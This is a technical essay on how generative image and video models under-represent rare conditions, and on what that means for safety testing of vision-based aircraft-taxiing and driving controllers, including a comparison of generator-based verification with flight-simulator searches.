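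A generator can lose modes even when they are no rarer than the others. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a standard test that puts a random handwritten digit into each of an image's three colour channels, which gives 1,000 roughly equally common combinations. A plain GAN produced about 133 of them. On a simpler task with 25 clusters of points, it found about 17, although 95 per cent of the points it generated were of high quality. Liu and colleagues explain that the discriminator changes slowly during training, so the generator can collapse onto whatever currently gets the best score. Several modified methods recovered all 1,000 combinations, so the loss is avoidable, at least when someone has counted the modes beforehand.

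### Training without randomness

*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (Yazici, Foo and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the training objective is blamed too much for missing modes. GAN training normally uses a small random batch of images and fresh random latent inputs at each step. Yazici and colleagues instead fixed one latent input for each of 12,800 training images and raised the batch size to 3,200, which worked about as well as using the whole set. They then measured the pixel difference, on a scale of 0 to 255, between real images and the closest generated image to each.

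On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the average difference was 4.9 with batches of 3,200 and 29.5 with batches of 50. For the worst-covered 5 per cent of images, where one would expect to find rare conditions, the differences were 7.4 and 50.9 respectively. The objective was the same throughout, so it can't be the only cause of poor coverage.

However, the generator had memorised its training set. When Yazici and colleagues kept the large batches but added noise to the latent inputs, the average difference on CIFAR-10 went back up to 32.2 after the same number of training steps. A failure search has to vary the latent input, so it needs a generator that works between the memorised points. The experiment shows that a GAN can cover every training image, but not that it can also produce a useful range of new ones. Larger batches still seem worth trying for runway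 images of 128 pixels, since 10,000 of those fit easily into a computer's memory.

### How diffusion models lose rare images

Diffusion training counts every recorded image, but a rare condition affects the loss only in proportion to its frequency. If glare appears in 0.5 per cent of the images and the model's error on them is 20 per cent higher than on the rest, the average loss rises by just 0.1 per cent.

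Kim, Wi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, call this loss inherently biased towards common images. Their evidence is indirect, because they tested a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, as a classifier. They added noise to a picture and chose the label with which the model best predicted that noise. This method correctly classified 79.2 per cent of 1,000 typical CIFAR-10 images, but only 73.1 per cent of 1,000 images from sparse regions of the dataset. The loss may not have caused this gap, since unusual pictures are harder for most classifiers, but fine-tuning the model to draw more unusual images narrowed the gap to about two points. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes more broadly, from earlier work, that both GANs and diffusion models tend to under-represent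 sparse regions.

When a diffusion model generates rare scenes, the results may be near-copies of its training images. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that as the training set grows, memorisation disappears first in dense regions of the data and last in sparse ones. A generator whose training set includes only three images of glare might therefore always place the sun at one of three heights when it produces glare, and an audit that checks only whether glare occurs would still pass it.

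Settings chosen after training can reduce variety further. Most diffusion models that take a label or a text prompt use classifier-free guidance. At each step, the sampler computes the direction $v(x \mid c)$ in which the model would move the image $x$ given the label $c$, and the direction $v(x)$ without a label, and exaggerates the difference:

$$v_\gamma(x \mid c) = \gamma\, v(x \mid c) + (1-\gamma)\, v(x).$$

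A guidance strength of γ = 1 changes nothing, while higher values give cleaner images with less variety. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve this exactly for a simplified model in which the labelled images form several clusters. Guidance stretches the clusters apart and then multiplies the density by a factor proportional to

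$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\,\|x_1\|^2\right),$$

where $x_1$ is the random noise from which the image started and the distance is scaled by the spread of the clusters. The factor is largest for the image that grows from zero noise, a kind of prototype, and other images lose weight relative to it. It never reaches zero, so in this model guidance causes missing weight and not missing support.

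Pfrommer and colleagues also tested FLUX-Klein-9B, a large image model, with prompts whose images split almost evenly between two kinds, such as a subject facing left or right. As γ rose, a growing share of the images matched the prototype, but some of the other kind remained. They didn't test a condition that starts at 0.5 per cent of images. If the prototype is an ordinary clear day, such a condition would presumably also become rarer as γ rose, and a much smaller drop would be enough for a test of a few thousand runs to miss it.

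GANs have a similar setting called truncation, which keeps the latent input close to the middle of its range. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, applied it to a face generator. Heavy truncation gave high-quality pictures that were very similar in colour, pose and background. Katz and colleagues applied a mild form of truncation when they cut the latent range to ±0.8.

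### Objects left out cleanly

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measures which objects a generator omits. It applies a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes, to 10,000 real photographs and 10,000 generated images, then compares the average area of each class. A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. Of three GANs trained on bedrooms, the oldest drew too few beds, curtains and cushions. The newest, StyleGAN, got those right but drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. Two random sets of 10,000 real bedroom photographs differed only slightly, so sampling error doesn't explain the gaps.

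A small area labelled as people could mean that the generator never draws them, or that it draws them too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing people and looked for the closest image the generator could produce. Searching over the latent input of a 15-layer generator tends to get stuck, so they searched over the output of an early layer instead. The later layers can produce every image the whole generator can, so if they can't produce an image, the whole generator can't either. The search found nearly perfect copies of images the generator had made, so a bad match for a real photograph is unlikely to be due to the search.

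The closest matches left out large human figures and fences entirely, but still looked like plausible pictures of churches.

Omissions are hard to spot by eye. An engineer would notice smeared pedestrians, but an empty pavement looks normal. Rare features are even harder to check. If glare belongs in 0.5 per cent of images, a perfect generator has about a 61 per cent chance of showing none in a batch of 100, so its absence from such a batch is very little evidence of a fault. Li and Malik argue more generally that people cannot remember enough of the training data to notice that generated images are less varied. They conclude that the great improvement in image quality is no evidence that generators have learned the full distribution.

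The generators that Bau and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones draw people much more reliably. Their method can also miss conditions that matter for safety. It concentrates on the most common classes because most classes don't appear in most images, and it can only count conditions on the network's list of classes.

### Recall and coverage

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' measure of recall needs no list of objects. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, so that similar images lie close together. Around each generated image $y_j$ one draws a ball that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the generated images, usually with $k = 3$. Recall is the share of the $N$ real images $x_i$ that lie inside at least one ball:

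$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,x_i \in \bigcup_j B\big(y_j, r_k(y_j)\big)\Big].$$

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes a measure called coverage, which puts the balls around the real images instead. Each ball reaches to its image's $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated image.

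Only coverage reacts properly to missing weight. Suppose glare images form a cluster of their own, and the generator draws glare at $r$ times its true frequency. With equal numbers of real and generated images, each close neighbour of a real glare image is itself real with a probability of about $1/(1+r)$. The ball is empty if the first $k$ neighbours are all real, so the coverage of glare images is about

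$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{1+r}\right)^{k}.$$

For $k = 5$, this gives 97 per cent at the true frequency, 38 per cent at a tenth of it, 5 per cent at a hundredth of it, and zero if glare is missing.

The balls used to measure recall grow to fill the gaps. If the generator draws fewer glare images, they lie further apart, and each one's ball must be larger to reach its third neighbour. A given real glare image still falls inside about $k$ balls on average. If only one generated glare image is left, its ball must extend to the ordinary images and may cover the entire glare cluster. Unrealistic images have the same effect, because they lie far from everything else and get very large balls.

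Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, demonstrate the problem using only real photographs, so image quality is not a factor. One set of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, stands in for the generator's output. When they cut the combined share of 900 classes from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, recall *rose* from 0.711 to 0.740. When they removed half of the classes, recall fell to 0.558.

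Recall detects missing support better, but it too can count missing content as covered. With 900 of the 1,000 classes gone, recall was still 0.362. The remaining classes make up a tenth of the reference images, so even if all of those counted as covered, at least 29 per cent of the images from the absent classes must have been counted as covered too. Some of these matches are reasonable, since ImageNet has nearly a hundred dog breeds and many look alike. But an unusual road marking also resembles an ordinary one, and the difference may be what makes the controller fail.

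### A condition that vanishes from the average

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 reference images, 50 of them with glare, and compares two generators. One is perfect, and the other is identical except that it never produces glare. A panel rates the realism of generated images from 0 to 1, giving ordinary images an average of 0.90 and glare images an average of 0.60 because glare looks odd. Assume the perfect generator's recall is 0.70, close to what Vashist and colleagues measured for real photographs.

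The engineer also computes a Fréchet distance, the basis of the most widely used quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares only the means and the covariances of the features. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ it is

$$(\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{real}}-\sigma_{\text{gen}})^2.$$

That feature could be sky brightness, with a mean of 0 in ordinary images, a mean of 6 in glare images, and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Across all the real images, the mean would then be 0.03 and the standard deviation 1.086.

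| Score | Perfect generator | No glare |
|---|---|---|
| Average realism | 0.8985 | 0.9000 |
| Fréchet distance | 0 | 0.008 |
| Recall, all 10,000 reference images | 0.700 | 0.697 |
| Recall, the 50 glare images only | 0.70 | 0 |

Realism improves slightly when glare disappears. The Fréchet distance is the same as if the generator had made every sky about a tenth of a standard deviation brighter or darker. In practice, noise would hide the change, since Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw FID vary by up to 14 per cent from one training iteration to the next. Overall recall drops by less than its sampling error of about 0.005. Only the last row shows the loss, and in practice its value would probably be above zero, because many images from absent classes were counted as covered in Vashist and colleagues' test.

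The engineer therefore has to compute recall or coverage separately for each condition, which means labelling the reference images first. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured recall by class for BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, and found large differences. Recall was very low for lemons and broccoli, but FID was quite good for both. FID can stay good despite low recall when the real images in a class vary little.

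### Recent generators

Vashist and colleagues measured about thirty generators on ImageNet with the same current feature network. Recall was 0.06 for BigGAN, 0.18 for the later StyleGAN-XL and 0.35 for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2, so the move from GANs to diffusion clearly helped. The improvement hardly shows in FID (lower is better), which was 2.09 for StyleGAN-XL and 1.92 for DiT-XL/2.

These figures use $k = 1$, which makes the balls small, so a recall of 0.35 doesn't mean that 65 per cent of real images are out of reach. In a separate test with a different feature network, even real photographs reached only about 0.5. The ranking by recall is also unreliable in places. A one-step generator had a recall of 0.38, above DiT-XL/2, although it did worse on every other measure. Coverage scores can be too high. Another one-step generator scored 0.50, 0.88 and 0.97 for $k$ = 1, 3 and 5, almost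 exactly what the formula above gives for a perfect generator, yet it trails the diffusion model on Vashist and colleagues' own measure.

That measure, called Chamfer distance, doesn't use balls. For coverage, it averages the distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. In the test that squeezed 900 classes, it rose steadily from 10.09 to 11.14, while recall rose when it should have fallen. The average can still hide poor coverage of a rare condition. If the distance for the 50 glare images rose from 10 to 15, the average over 10,000 images would rise by only 0.025. But each real image has its own distance, so an engineer can sort the reference images by distance and look at the worst-covered hundred without guessing beforehand which condition is missing.

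In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of measures with simple checks on artificial data, and all of them failed many of the checks. Two of the checks correspond to the two ways of losing a condition. Recall and coverage both responded properly when they removed nine of ten modes one after another, but only coverage did when they gradually reduced the weight of all nine at once. They advise that "no metric is suitable for absolute evaluations", so a recall above, say, 0.6 doesn't establish that a generator is fit for testing. They accept that an imperfect measure can be useful, but reply that real data will probably combine several of the failure cases.

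The checks don't always give the same results when repeated. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), which proposes improved measures in response, reran them with the original code and got seven different results. It attributes the differences to random seeds that change between runs. The results are so one-sided that these differences don't overturn the broad finding.

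### What an audit can't find

An audit compares generated images with reference images, so it can't detect a condition missing from both. As with measuring ε, such a gap is likely when both sets come from the same recordings. Reference images from other seasons, places and cameras help, but only with conditions that appear in them.

The distance between images is the other weak point. In a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a stray streak of paint that covers 80 pixels and raises each from 0.3 to 0.9 changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.6 × √80, or 5.4. Darkening the whole image by 0.03, which hardly anyone would notice, changes it by 0.03 × 256, or 7.7. The streak is the smaller change by this measure, though it's the one that might steer an aircraft off the taxiway. The same caution applies to the distance test that Katz and colleagues ran on their runway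 images.

Feature networks avoid some of this but may overlook differences in position. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose features from a late layer of an object classifier because they gave better results, presumably because they put less emphasis on the exact spatial arrangement. That helps when counting kinds of photograph, but a controller that steers by the position of a painted line depends mostly on the exact arrangement, and two images with the line half a metre apart may count as a match.

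Räisä and colleagues tested an extreme version of this, in which real and generated data differ greatly in one dimension and agree in many others. None of the measures passed, and in those based on plain distance, the agreement in the other dimensions masked the difference. A dead row of pixels in an otherwise ordinary image poses the same kind of problem. In Vashist and colleagues' experiment with damaged photographs, recall was similarly insensitive, staying at 0.99 or above while the noise became plainly visible. That test favored high recall, however, because the reference set included the undamaged original of every picture. Chamfer distance did respond to the damage, but it would rank the dead row by how far it moves the features, not by how it affects the steering.

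## Aircraft taxiing: one task tested with a generator and with a flight simulator

An audit can show that a generator leaves out a condition, but only a closed-loop test with that condition present can show whether the controller would fail there. Researchers have tested closely related controllers for steering an aircraft along a runway, both with a learned generator and in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator that computes its images from a model of the airport, the weather and the sun. For each failure they found in X-Plane, one can check whether the generator's training images could have contained the cause.

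### The controller and its small images

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built the controller that Katz and colleagues later verified, and described it in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. In the flight simulator X-Plane, a Cessna 208B taxis at five metres per second along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. Once a second, a neural network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A fixed rule turns the two estimates into a steering command.

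Julian and colleagues shrink each picture before the network receives it. They crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the rest to 128 by 256 grey pixels, and divide it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each square becomes one pixel of the final 8-by-16 image, and its value is the average of the square's 16 brightest pixels. They then shift all values by the same amount so that the mean is 0.5, which helps the network cope with different lighting.

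These steps affect which conditions can matter. A dark tyre mark barely changes a square's value unless it covers more than 240 of the 256 pixels, because otherwise 16 clean ones remain, but even a thin line of bright paint changes the value. The final shift cancels a uniform rise or fall in brightness, but dim light also reduces contrast. Halving the brightness of tarmac at 0.3 and paint at 0.9 reduces the difference between them from 0.6 to 0.3, and a shift cannot restore the lost contrast.

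The controller did well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations, 100 in each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20° off course. After 20 seconds, it was within about a metre of the centreline in every simulation.

They then searched for small disturbances to the images that would make the controller fail. When each pixel could change by at most 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, they found a sequence that pushed the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At a limit of 0.027, they found no failure. When they replayed one of the harmful sequences from different starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. The network is apparently easier to mislead when it has no dash as a reference.

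### A generator for 200 metres of runway

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove the controller safe, so they needed a generator small enough for a verifier to handle. They trained it on 10,000 images taken in X-Plane at random positions within a 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway. Katz, Corso and Strong describe this stretch as "clean" in *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, the public code for a course project on the same task. They also list the controller's own training data, 51,463 images from runs in which the aircraft snaked down the entire runway.

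The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two latent inputs. Distance along the runway isn't an input, although it changes the image a good deal, because the centreline dashes move towards the camera as the aircraft rolls forward. The latent inputs have to account for that movement. They would also have to account for anything found at only one place on the runway, such as a painted marking or a junction, which they can do only if the training images show it.

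The full GAN generator has 2.76 million parameters, and Katz and colleagues made two simplified generators to replace it. One of these was the collapsed generator that appeared to draw only views from between the dashes. They detected the collapse by searching the latent range $Z$ for the closest match to each training image $x$, taken in state $s$:

$$d(x) = \min_{z \in Z} \| x - g(s,z) \|.$$

If a generator draws only gaps, a picture with a dash in the foreground has no near match, and its distance stays large however thorough the search. The other simplified generator did better on this measure, so Katz and colleagues used it for the proof. But the measure relies on the training images, so it can't detect what is missing from them, and the team made no separate validation set for the generator.

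### The guarantee

Katz and colleagues trimmed the latent range to ±0.8 to remove images with artefacts, then joined the generator to the controller and divided the states into 16,384 cells. The grid extends 11 metres to each side of the centreline and 30° to each side of straight ahead, so each cell is about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree deep. For each cell, a verifier bounds the smallest and largest steering commands over every state in the cell and every latent input in the range. The equations of motion turn these bounds into a range of next states, and every cell that this range touches counts as reachable.

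The analysis starts with all positions within 10 metres of the centreline and all headings within 10°, about 5,000 cells in total. Repeating the step shows where the aircraft could be at each later moment. Katz and colleagues conclude that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it close to the centreline within 16 seconds.

Within its limits, this is a strong result. The guarantee holds even if the generator produces some images too rarely (missing weight), but Katz and colleagues state that it applies only to images their generator can produce, so it does not cover images that are missing entirely (missing support). The aircraft travels 80 metres in 16 seconds, and the guarantee assumes that those 80 metres look like some part of the 200 metres in the training images.

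One could try to extend the guarantee by padding each generated image with a margin ε, as Ma and colleagues do in their theorem. Julian and colleagues' search suggests that this controller could tolerate very little padding. A margin of 0.028 per pixel would include the disturbed images that pushed the aircraft off the taxiway, at least with the steering rule they used. Akinwande and colleagues measured a root-mean-square error of about 0.041 between new X-Plane frames and images from the generators that Katz and colleagues released. The comparison is rough because the two papers may scale brightness differently, and if Akinwande and colleagues set the latent inputs to zero, as they did for the pictures they show, some of the error comes from a dash in the wrong place. Still, it gives no reason to think a usable margin exists.

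### What the collapsed generator would have concluded

Katz and colleagues verified the controller only with the better generator, so their paper doesn't show whether it would have passed with the collapsed one. The verifier finds the smallest and largest steering commands over all images for a cell, and removing images can't widen that range. So if the collapsed generator drew the gap views exactly as the better one does and drew nothing else, an exact verifier would have passed the controller with both. The collapse could then have done harm only by hiding a failure that requires a dash in view.

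Such a failure seems unlikely for this controller. Julian and colleagues found it easiest to mislead in the gaps between dashes, and the collapsed generator kept those views. A generator that had collapsed onto views with a dash would have been more dangerous, because it would have removed the controller's weak spot from the test. But a collapsed generator's remaining images may differ from those of a good one, so only a rerun could settle this.

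### Boeing's network in the flight simulator

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested a different network on the same kind of task. Boeing had built it as an experimental prototype and at first didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't aim at known gaps. (The published figures come from a second round, for which the researchers trained their own version with Boeing's settings. The results were qualitatively the same.)

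The search covered conditions that X-Plane can render. Each run had a random time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six cloud types, and sometimes rain. The aircraft started anywhere in the first 2,000 metres of the runway, up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30° off course. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

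The aircraft met this specification in 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. To find out which component was at fault, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs, replacing the network's estimates with the true position and heading. The aircraft then met the specification every time, so the network's errors accounted for all of these failures.

Plotting the results against each condition suggested several causes. The aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning, which Fremont and colleagues attributed to dim light. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and images from the runs show that the crossing interrupts the centreline and edge markings. Runs that started in this stretch made up 7.5 per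 cent of the total, so the intersection may explain much of the 9.1 per cent, although the paper doesn't break that figure down.

A third cause, the aircraft's own shadow, was harder to find. Performance was poor between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, even though the runway is bright then, and better under dark cloud. Comparing images from different hours, Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the clear-sky test with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

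This is better evidence than the plots because only one thing changed between the two runs. Few engineers would have listed the aircraft's shadow as a hazard beforehand. The search found it because X-Plane automatically computes shadows from the sun's position, whereas a learned generator produces them only if they appear in its training images.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from the whole range of conditions. The aircraft met the specification in 82 per cent of runs and left the runway in 3.9 per cent. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions left it in 0.6 per cent. Performance became consistent throughout the day, which supports the diagnosis of dim light and shadow, but the intersection remained a problem. Training with many more images of the intersection raised the success rate to 86 per cent, though the aircraft still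 typically strayed several metres there and did worse elsewhere on the runway. In a separate attempt, they added only intersection images to an existing training set, enlarging it by a fifth, and the success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent.

### A side marking in place of the centreline

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) uses a set-up closer to that of Katz and colleagues. The runway, speed and steering rule are the same, and a run also counts as a failure when the aircraft is 10 metres from the centreline. But the network takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels directly from X-Plane.

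Their method works backwards from the failures. They place a 101 × 101 × 101 grid over the aircraft's position across the runway, its position along the runway and its heading. At each of these roughly one million points, they render an image in X-Plane and store the controller's steering command. They then use the stored commands to calculate which starting states eventually lead off the runway. This took about 6.5 hours because they render each image only once, whereas simulating a full run from every point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The result is a numerical approximation on a grid, not a proof.

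When the aircraft started 110 metres along the runway in the morning, the set of dangerous states was unusually large on the right-hand side. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of these states and saw a painted strip at the side of the runway in the images. The aircraft steered towards the strip as if it were the centreline and left the runway.

They confirmed the cause by covering the strip in the image with a patch the colour of the runway. The aircraft then completed its task from the same start. It also did so at 9 pm without the patch, because the strip was too dark to make out. When they blended the morning strip into the night-time image at different strengths, the error in the estimated position fell as the strip got darker.

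Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to find each occurrence of this failure. An engineer who ran 100 would have about a 50 per cent chance of missing it, even if the strip were rendered perfectly.

Darkness caused a different failure farther along the runway. When the aircraft started near the left edge at 190 metres, it reached the centreline in the morning but left the runway at night, when the centreline was too faint. Daylight tests alone would miss this failure. Testing only at night, on the assumption that the worst-looking lighting is the hardest case, would miss the failure involving the side strip.

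### Which causes could the generator have drawn?

The side strip probably didn't appear in the generator's training images, though this isn't established. Katz and colleagues' training stretch covers about 300 to 500 metres along the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal's grid covers 100 to 250 metres, and the strip affects runs that start at 110 metres. If both measure from the same end of the runway, the strip lies behind the camera in every training image. Both used the same runway in the same simulator, so a shared origin is plausible, but Chakraborty and Bansal don't state where their zero is. The description of the training stretch as "clean" also suggests that the strip was absent, though it's unclear which markings the stretch was free of.

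The runway intersection is an easier case. On a runway like the one Fremont and colleagues used, a random 200-metre stretch of the first 2,000 metres would overlap the troublesome 150 metres about one time in five. A stretch chosen for being clean would be unlikely to overlap them.

| Failure | Could the generator's training images contain the cause? | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft follows a side marking | Probably not, assuming a shared origin | Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking and the run succeeded |
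| Aircraft veers off at a runway intersection | Almost certainly not | Fremont and colleagues matched the failures to the airport map and the images |
| Aircraft loses the centreline in dim morning light | Only if recorded at that hour | Fremont and colleagues saw consistent failures, which retraining on all hours removed |
| The aircraft's own shadow disrupts the estimates | Only the shadow at the hour recorded | Fremont and colleagues switched shadows off and the fluctuations disappeared |
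| Centreline too dark to make out at night | No, as night was outside the conditions covered | Chakraborty and Bansal compared the same start in the morning and at night |
| Little of the runway in view near its edge | Yes, because this depends on position and heading | Chakraborty and Bansal mapped the network's errors by position and heading |
| Small pixel changes between the dashes | The view, yes; the pixel changes, no | Julian and colleagues replayed the changes from different starting points |

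Six of the seven failures depend on something that the generator's training images probably or certainly lacked, or showed in one form at most. Trimming the latent range less or searching it longer would not have revealed these failures. The seventh occurs near the runway's edge, where the camera may point away from the centre and show little of the runway, and the network's estimates get much worse. The generator takes position and heading as inputs, so it can produce this view as readily as any other.

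Some omissions are harmless, and how much one matters depends on the controller as well as the generator. Fremont and colleagues originally varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, using a plug-in they had written to draw it in X-Plane. They dropped the mark from the search after finding that it had a negligible effect on Boeing's network. They give no figures, and another network might react differently. But a generator without tyre marks would apparently have missed nothing important for Boeing's network, even though the marks are common on real runways and an audit would count their absence as a blind spot.

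### Different networks and different rules

Nobody has run one controller through all of these tests. The table therefore lists failures that testing with a generator like this one would miss, but it doesn't show that the controller Katz and colleagues verified has any of them. Julian and colleagues' 400 runs, which used X-Plane's images throughout, are some evidence that it copes with cloud and ordinary daylight. Those runs didn't cover early morning or night, and they started within 5 metres of the centreline, whereas the side marking caused failures nearer the edge. Even if they had covered the right starting states, a failure that occurs once in 145 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of not appearing.

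The 55.2 per cent success rate does not measure what the generator missed either, because the two studies used different limits. Fremont and colleagues required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, while Katz and colleagues set the edge of the runway at 10 metres. An aircraft that settles 2 metres from the centreline would fail the first test but pass the second. The 9.1 per cent of runs that left the runway is a fairer comparison, but those runs began up to 30° off course, and the guarantee covers starts only up to 10°. Some of Chakraborty and Bansal's dangerous starts may also lie outside that limit, since their grid goes up to 28°.

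A decisive experiment would take the controller and generator that Katz and colleagues used, keep the same starting states, and replace only the generator's images with X-Plane's, first on the 200-metre stretch and then along the whole runway at several hours of the day. Failures on the stretch would mean that the generator had failed to reproduce something in its training data. If failures appeared only in the wider test, they would measure the effect of collecting so little data. Much of what this needs is already public, including a script from Katz, Corso and Strong that steers their simplified aircraft with images from X-Plane.

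### Later work on the benchmark

These studies date from 2020 to 2022, and their networks and generators are tiny by present standards. Later researchers have mostly made the verification more exact. Cai and colleagues analysed several steps at once, so less error builds up between steps. From the same starting states, their rerun of the original method settled into a region of 661 cells, and their best version into one of 240. Their rerun took 22 seconds of simulated time to settle, compared with the 16 seconds Katz and colleagues reported, possibly because the two papers judge settling differently. The smaller region shows more precisely where the aircraft can end up, but the analysis covers the same generated images, so the side marking and the intersection remain untested. Akinwande and colleagues changed the generator, giving it latent inputs with a physical meaning.

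Later work with the simulator covered more conditions. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) again reports a case in which runway markings lead the aircraft off the runway, and adds a monitor that slows the aircraft when it flags an image as dangerous. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extended the analysis to morning, evening and night, each under clear and overcast skies. A grid becomes too large with that many variables, so they trained a neural network to approximate the set of dangerous states. They again found cases in which runway markings were mistaken for the centreline.

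The original generator is still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built on the joined network of Katz and colleagues, with its two state inputs and two latent inputs. Competitors must check whether the network's output stays within a given margin of a simpler, piecewise linear model. This is a reasonable test of a verifier's speed and precision, but a pass provides no evidence about how an aircraft would behave beyond the 200 metres on which Katz and colleagues trained the generator.

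## Video world models that leave out collisions and failed actions

In the taxiing tests, the learned generator supplied only the images. Ordinary equations of motion determined the aircraft's motion, so a bad steering command always took it towards the edge of the runway. A world model also replaces those equations, so it can leave out the consequences of an action, such as a collision.

### Testing a controller inside a video

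A test begins with one real camera image. The controller chooses an action, the world model generates a short video of the result, and the controller receives the last frame as its next image. At the end, a person or another neural network judges from the video whether the run succeeded. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which studies how to build such models for robots, lists three things a tester may want them to predict correctly: the ranking of several controllers, each one's success rate, and the risks each one runs. A model can do well on one and badly on another.

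Many studies use a simpler test that plays back a controller's recorded actions in the world model. This checks the model's predictions, but not how the controller would react to generated images.

### Why the safe ending wins

Risky moments in driving recordings nearly always end safely, usually because the driver reacts in time. Robot datasets have the same bias because they consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

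Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest how this could affect a world model. Let $o$ be the starting image, $a$ the actions and $v$ the video. They propose that the model in effect learns a product,

$$p(v \mid o, a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(v \mid o, a),$$

where the first factor is what usually follows such an image and the second is the influence of the actions. Suppose a gripper closes just beside a cup. If recordings that start this way end with the cup in the air 99 times out of 100, and the action favours a failed grasp by 20 to 1, the odds are still about 5 to 1 for success. The model would lift the cup in 83 per cent of its videos. This is a hypothesis about what the networks learn, but it fits the results below.

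Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also note in *World Models Dream of Success* that a recording normally contains one action for each starting scene. A model can therefore fit the outcome without learning what a different action would have done in the same scene.

### One hundred accidents

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* measures the problem on real accidents. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took 100 dashcam videos in which the car carrying the camera crashes. They gave each world model one frame from about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before the impact and the path the car actually drove, and had it generate 25 frames. The models were given no information about how other road users would move. People then labelled each video as showing a collision or not, with the model names hidden and the order shuffled.

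Vista, a published driving world model, showed the collision in only 9 of the 100 scenes when it started half a second before impact, with little left to predict. Another model, GEM, showed it in 12. Both did worse from earlier starting points. The 95 per cent intervals are about 5 to 16 per cent for Vista and 7 to 20 per cent for GEM, so the small sample doesn't explain the low rates.

The team also recorded how the videos avoided the collision. Most often, the camera car left its intended path, for example by slowing down or stopping. In other videos, relative motion stopped because the other vehicle kept pace with the camera car or the whole scene froze. These two outcomes account for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished. Vista made a van disappear as it crossed in front of the car, while GEM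 stopped the car.

The car that leaves its path is especially misleading in a controller test. If the controller decides to keep driving and the video shows the car braking, the controller gets credit for a decision it didn't make. (The team had to estimate the paths from the dashcam footage, so errors in them may explain some of the deviations.)

### Training on accident videos

The Wisconsin team trained their own model on nearly equal parts routine driving and real accident videos, with the extra weight on nearby road users described earlier. Given the same frames and paths, the model showed the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes half a second before impact.

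Crash clips made up 41 per cent of the model's training samples, so it might have learned to produce crashes everywhere. The team tested this on 50 uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection. The model generated a false collision in 8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of ordinary city driving, none of the three exceeded 1 per cent. The model therefore does not produce crashes merely because the footage looks like dashcam video. Its video quality scores on routine driving, including FID, were similar to or better than those of the other two, so an engineer could not have used them to identify models that leave out collisions.

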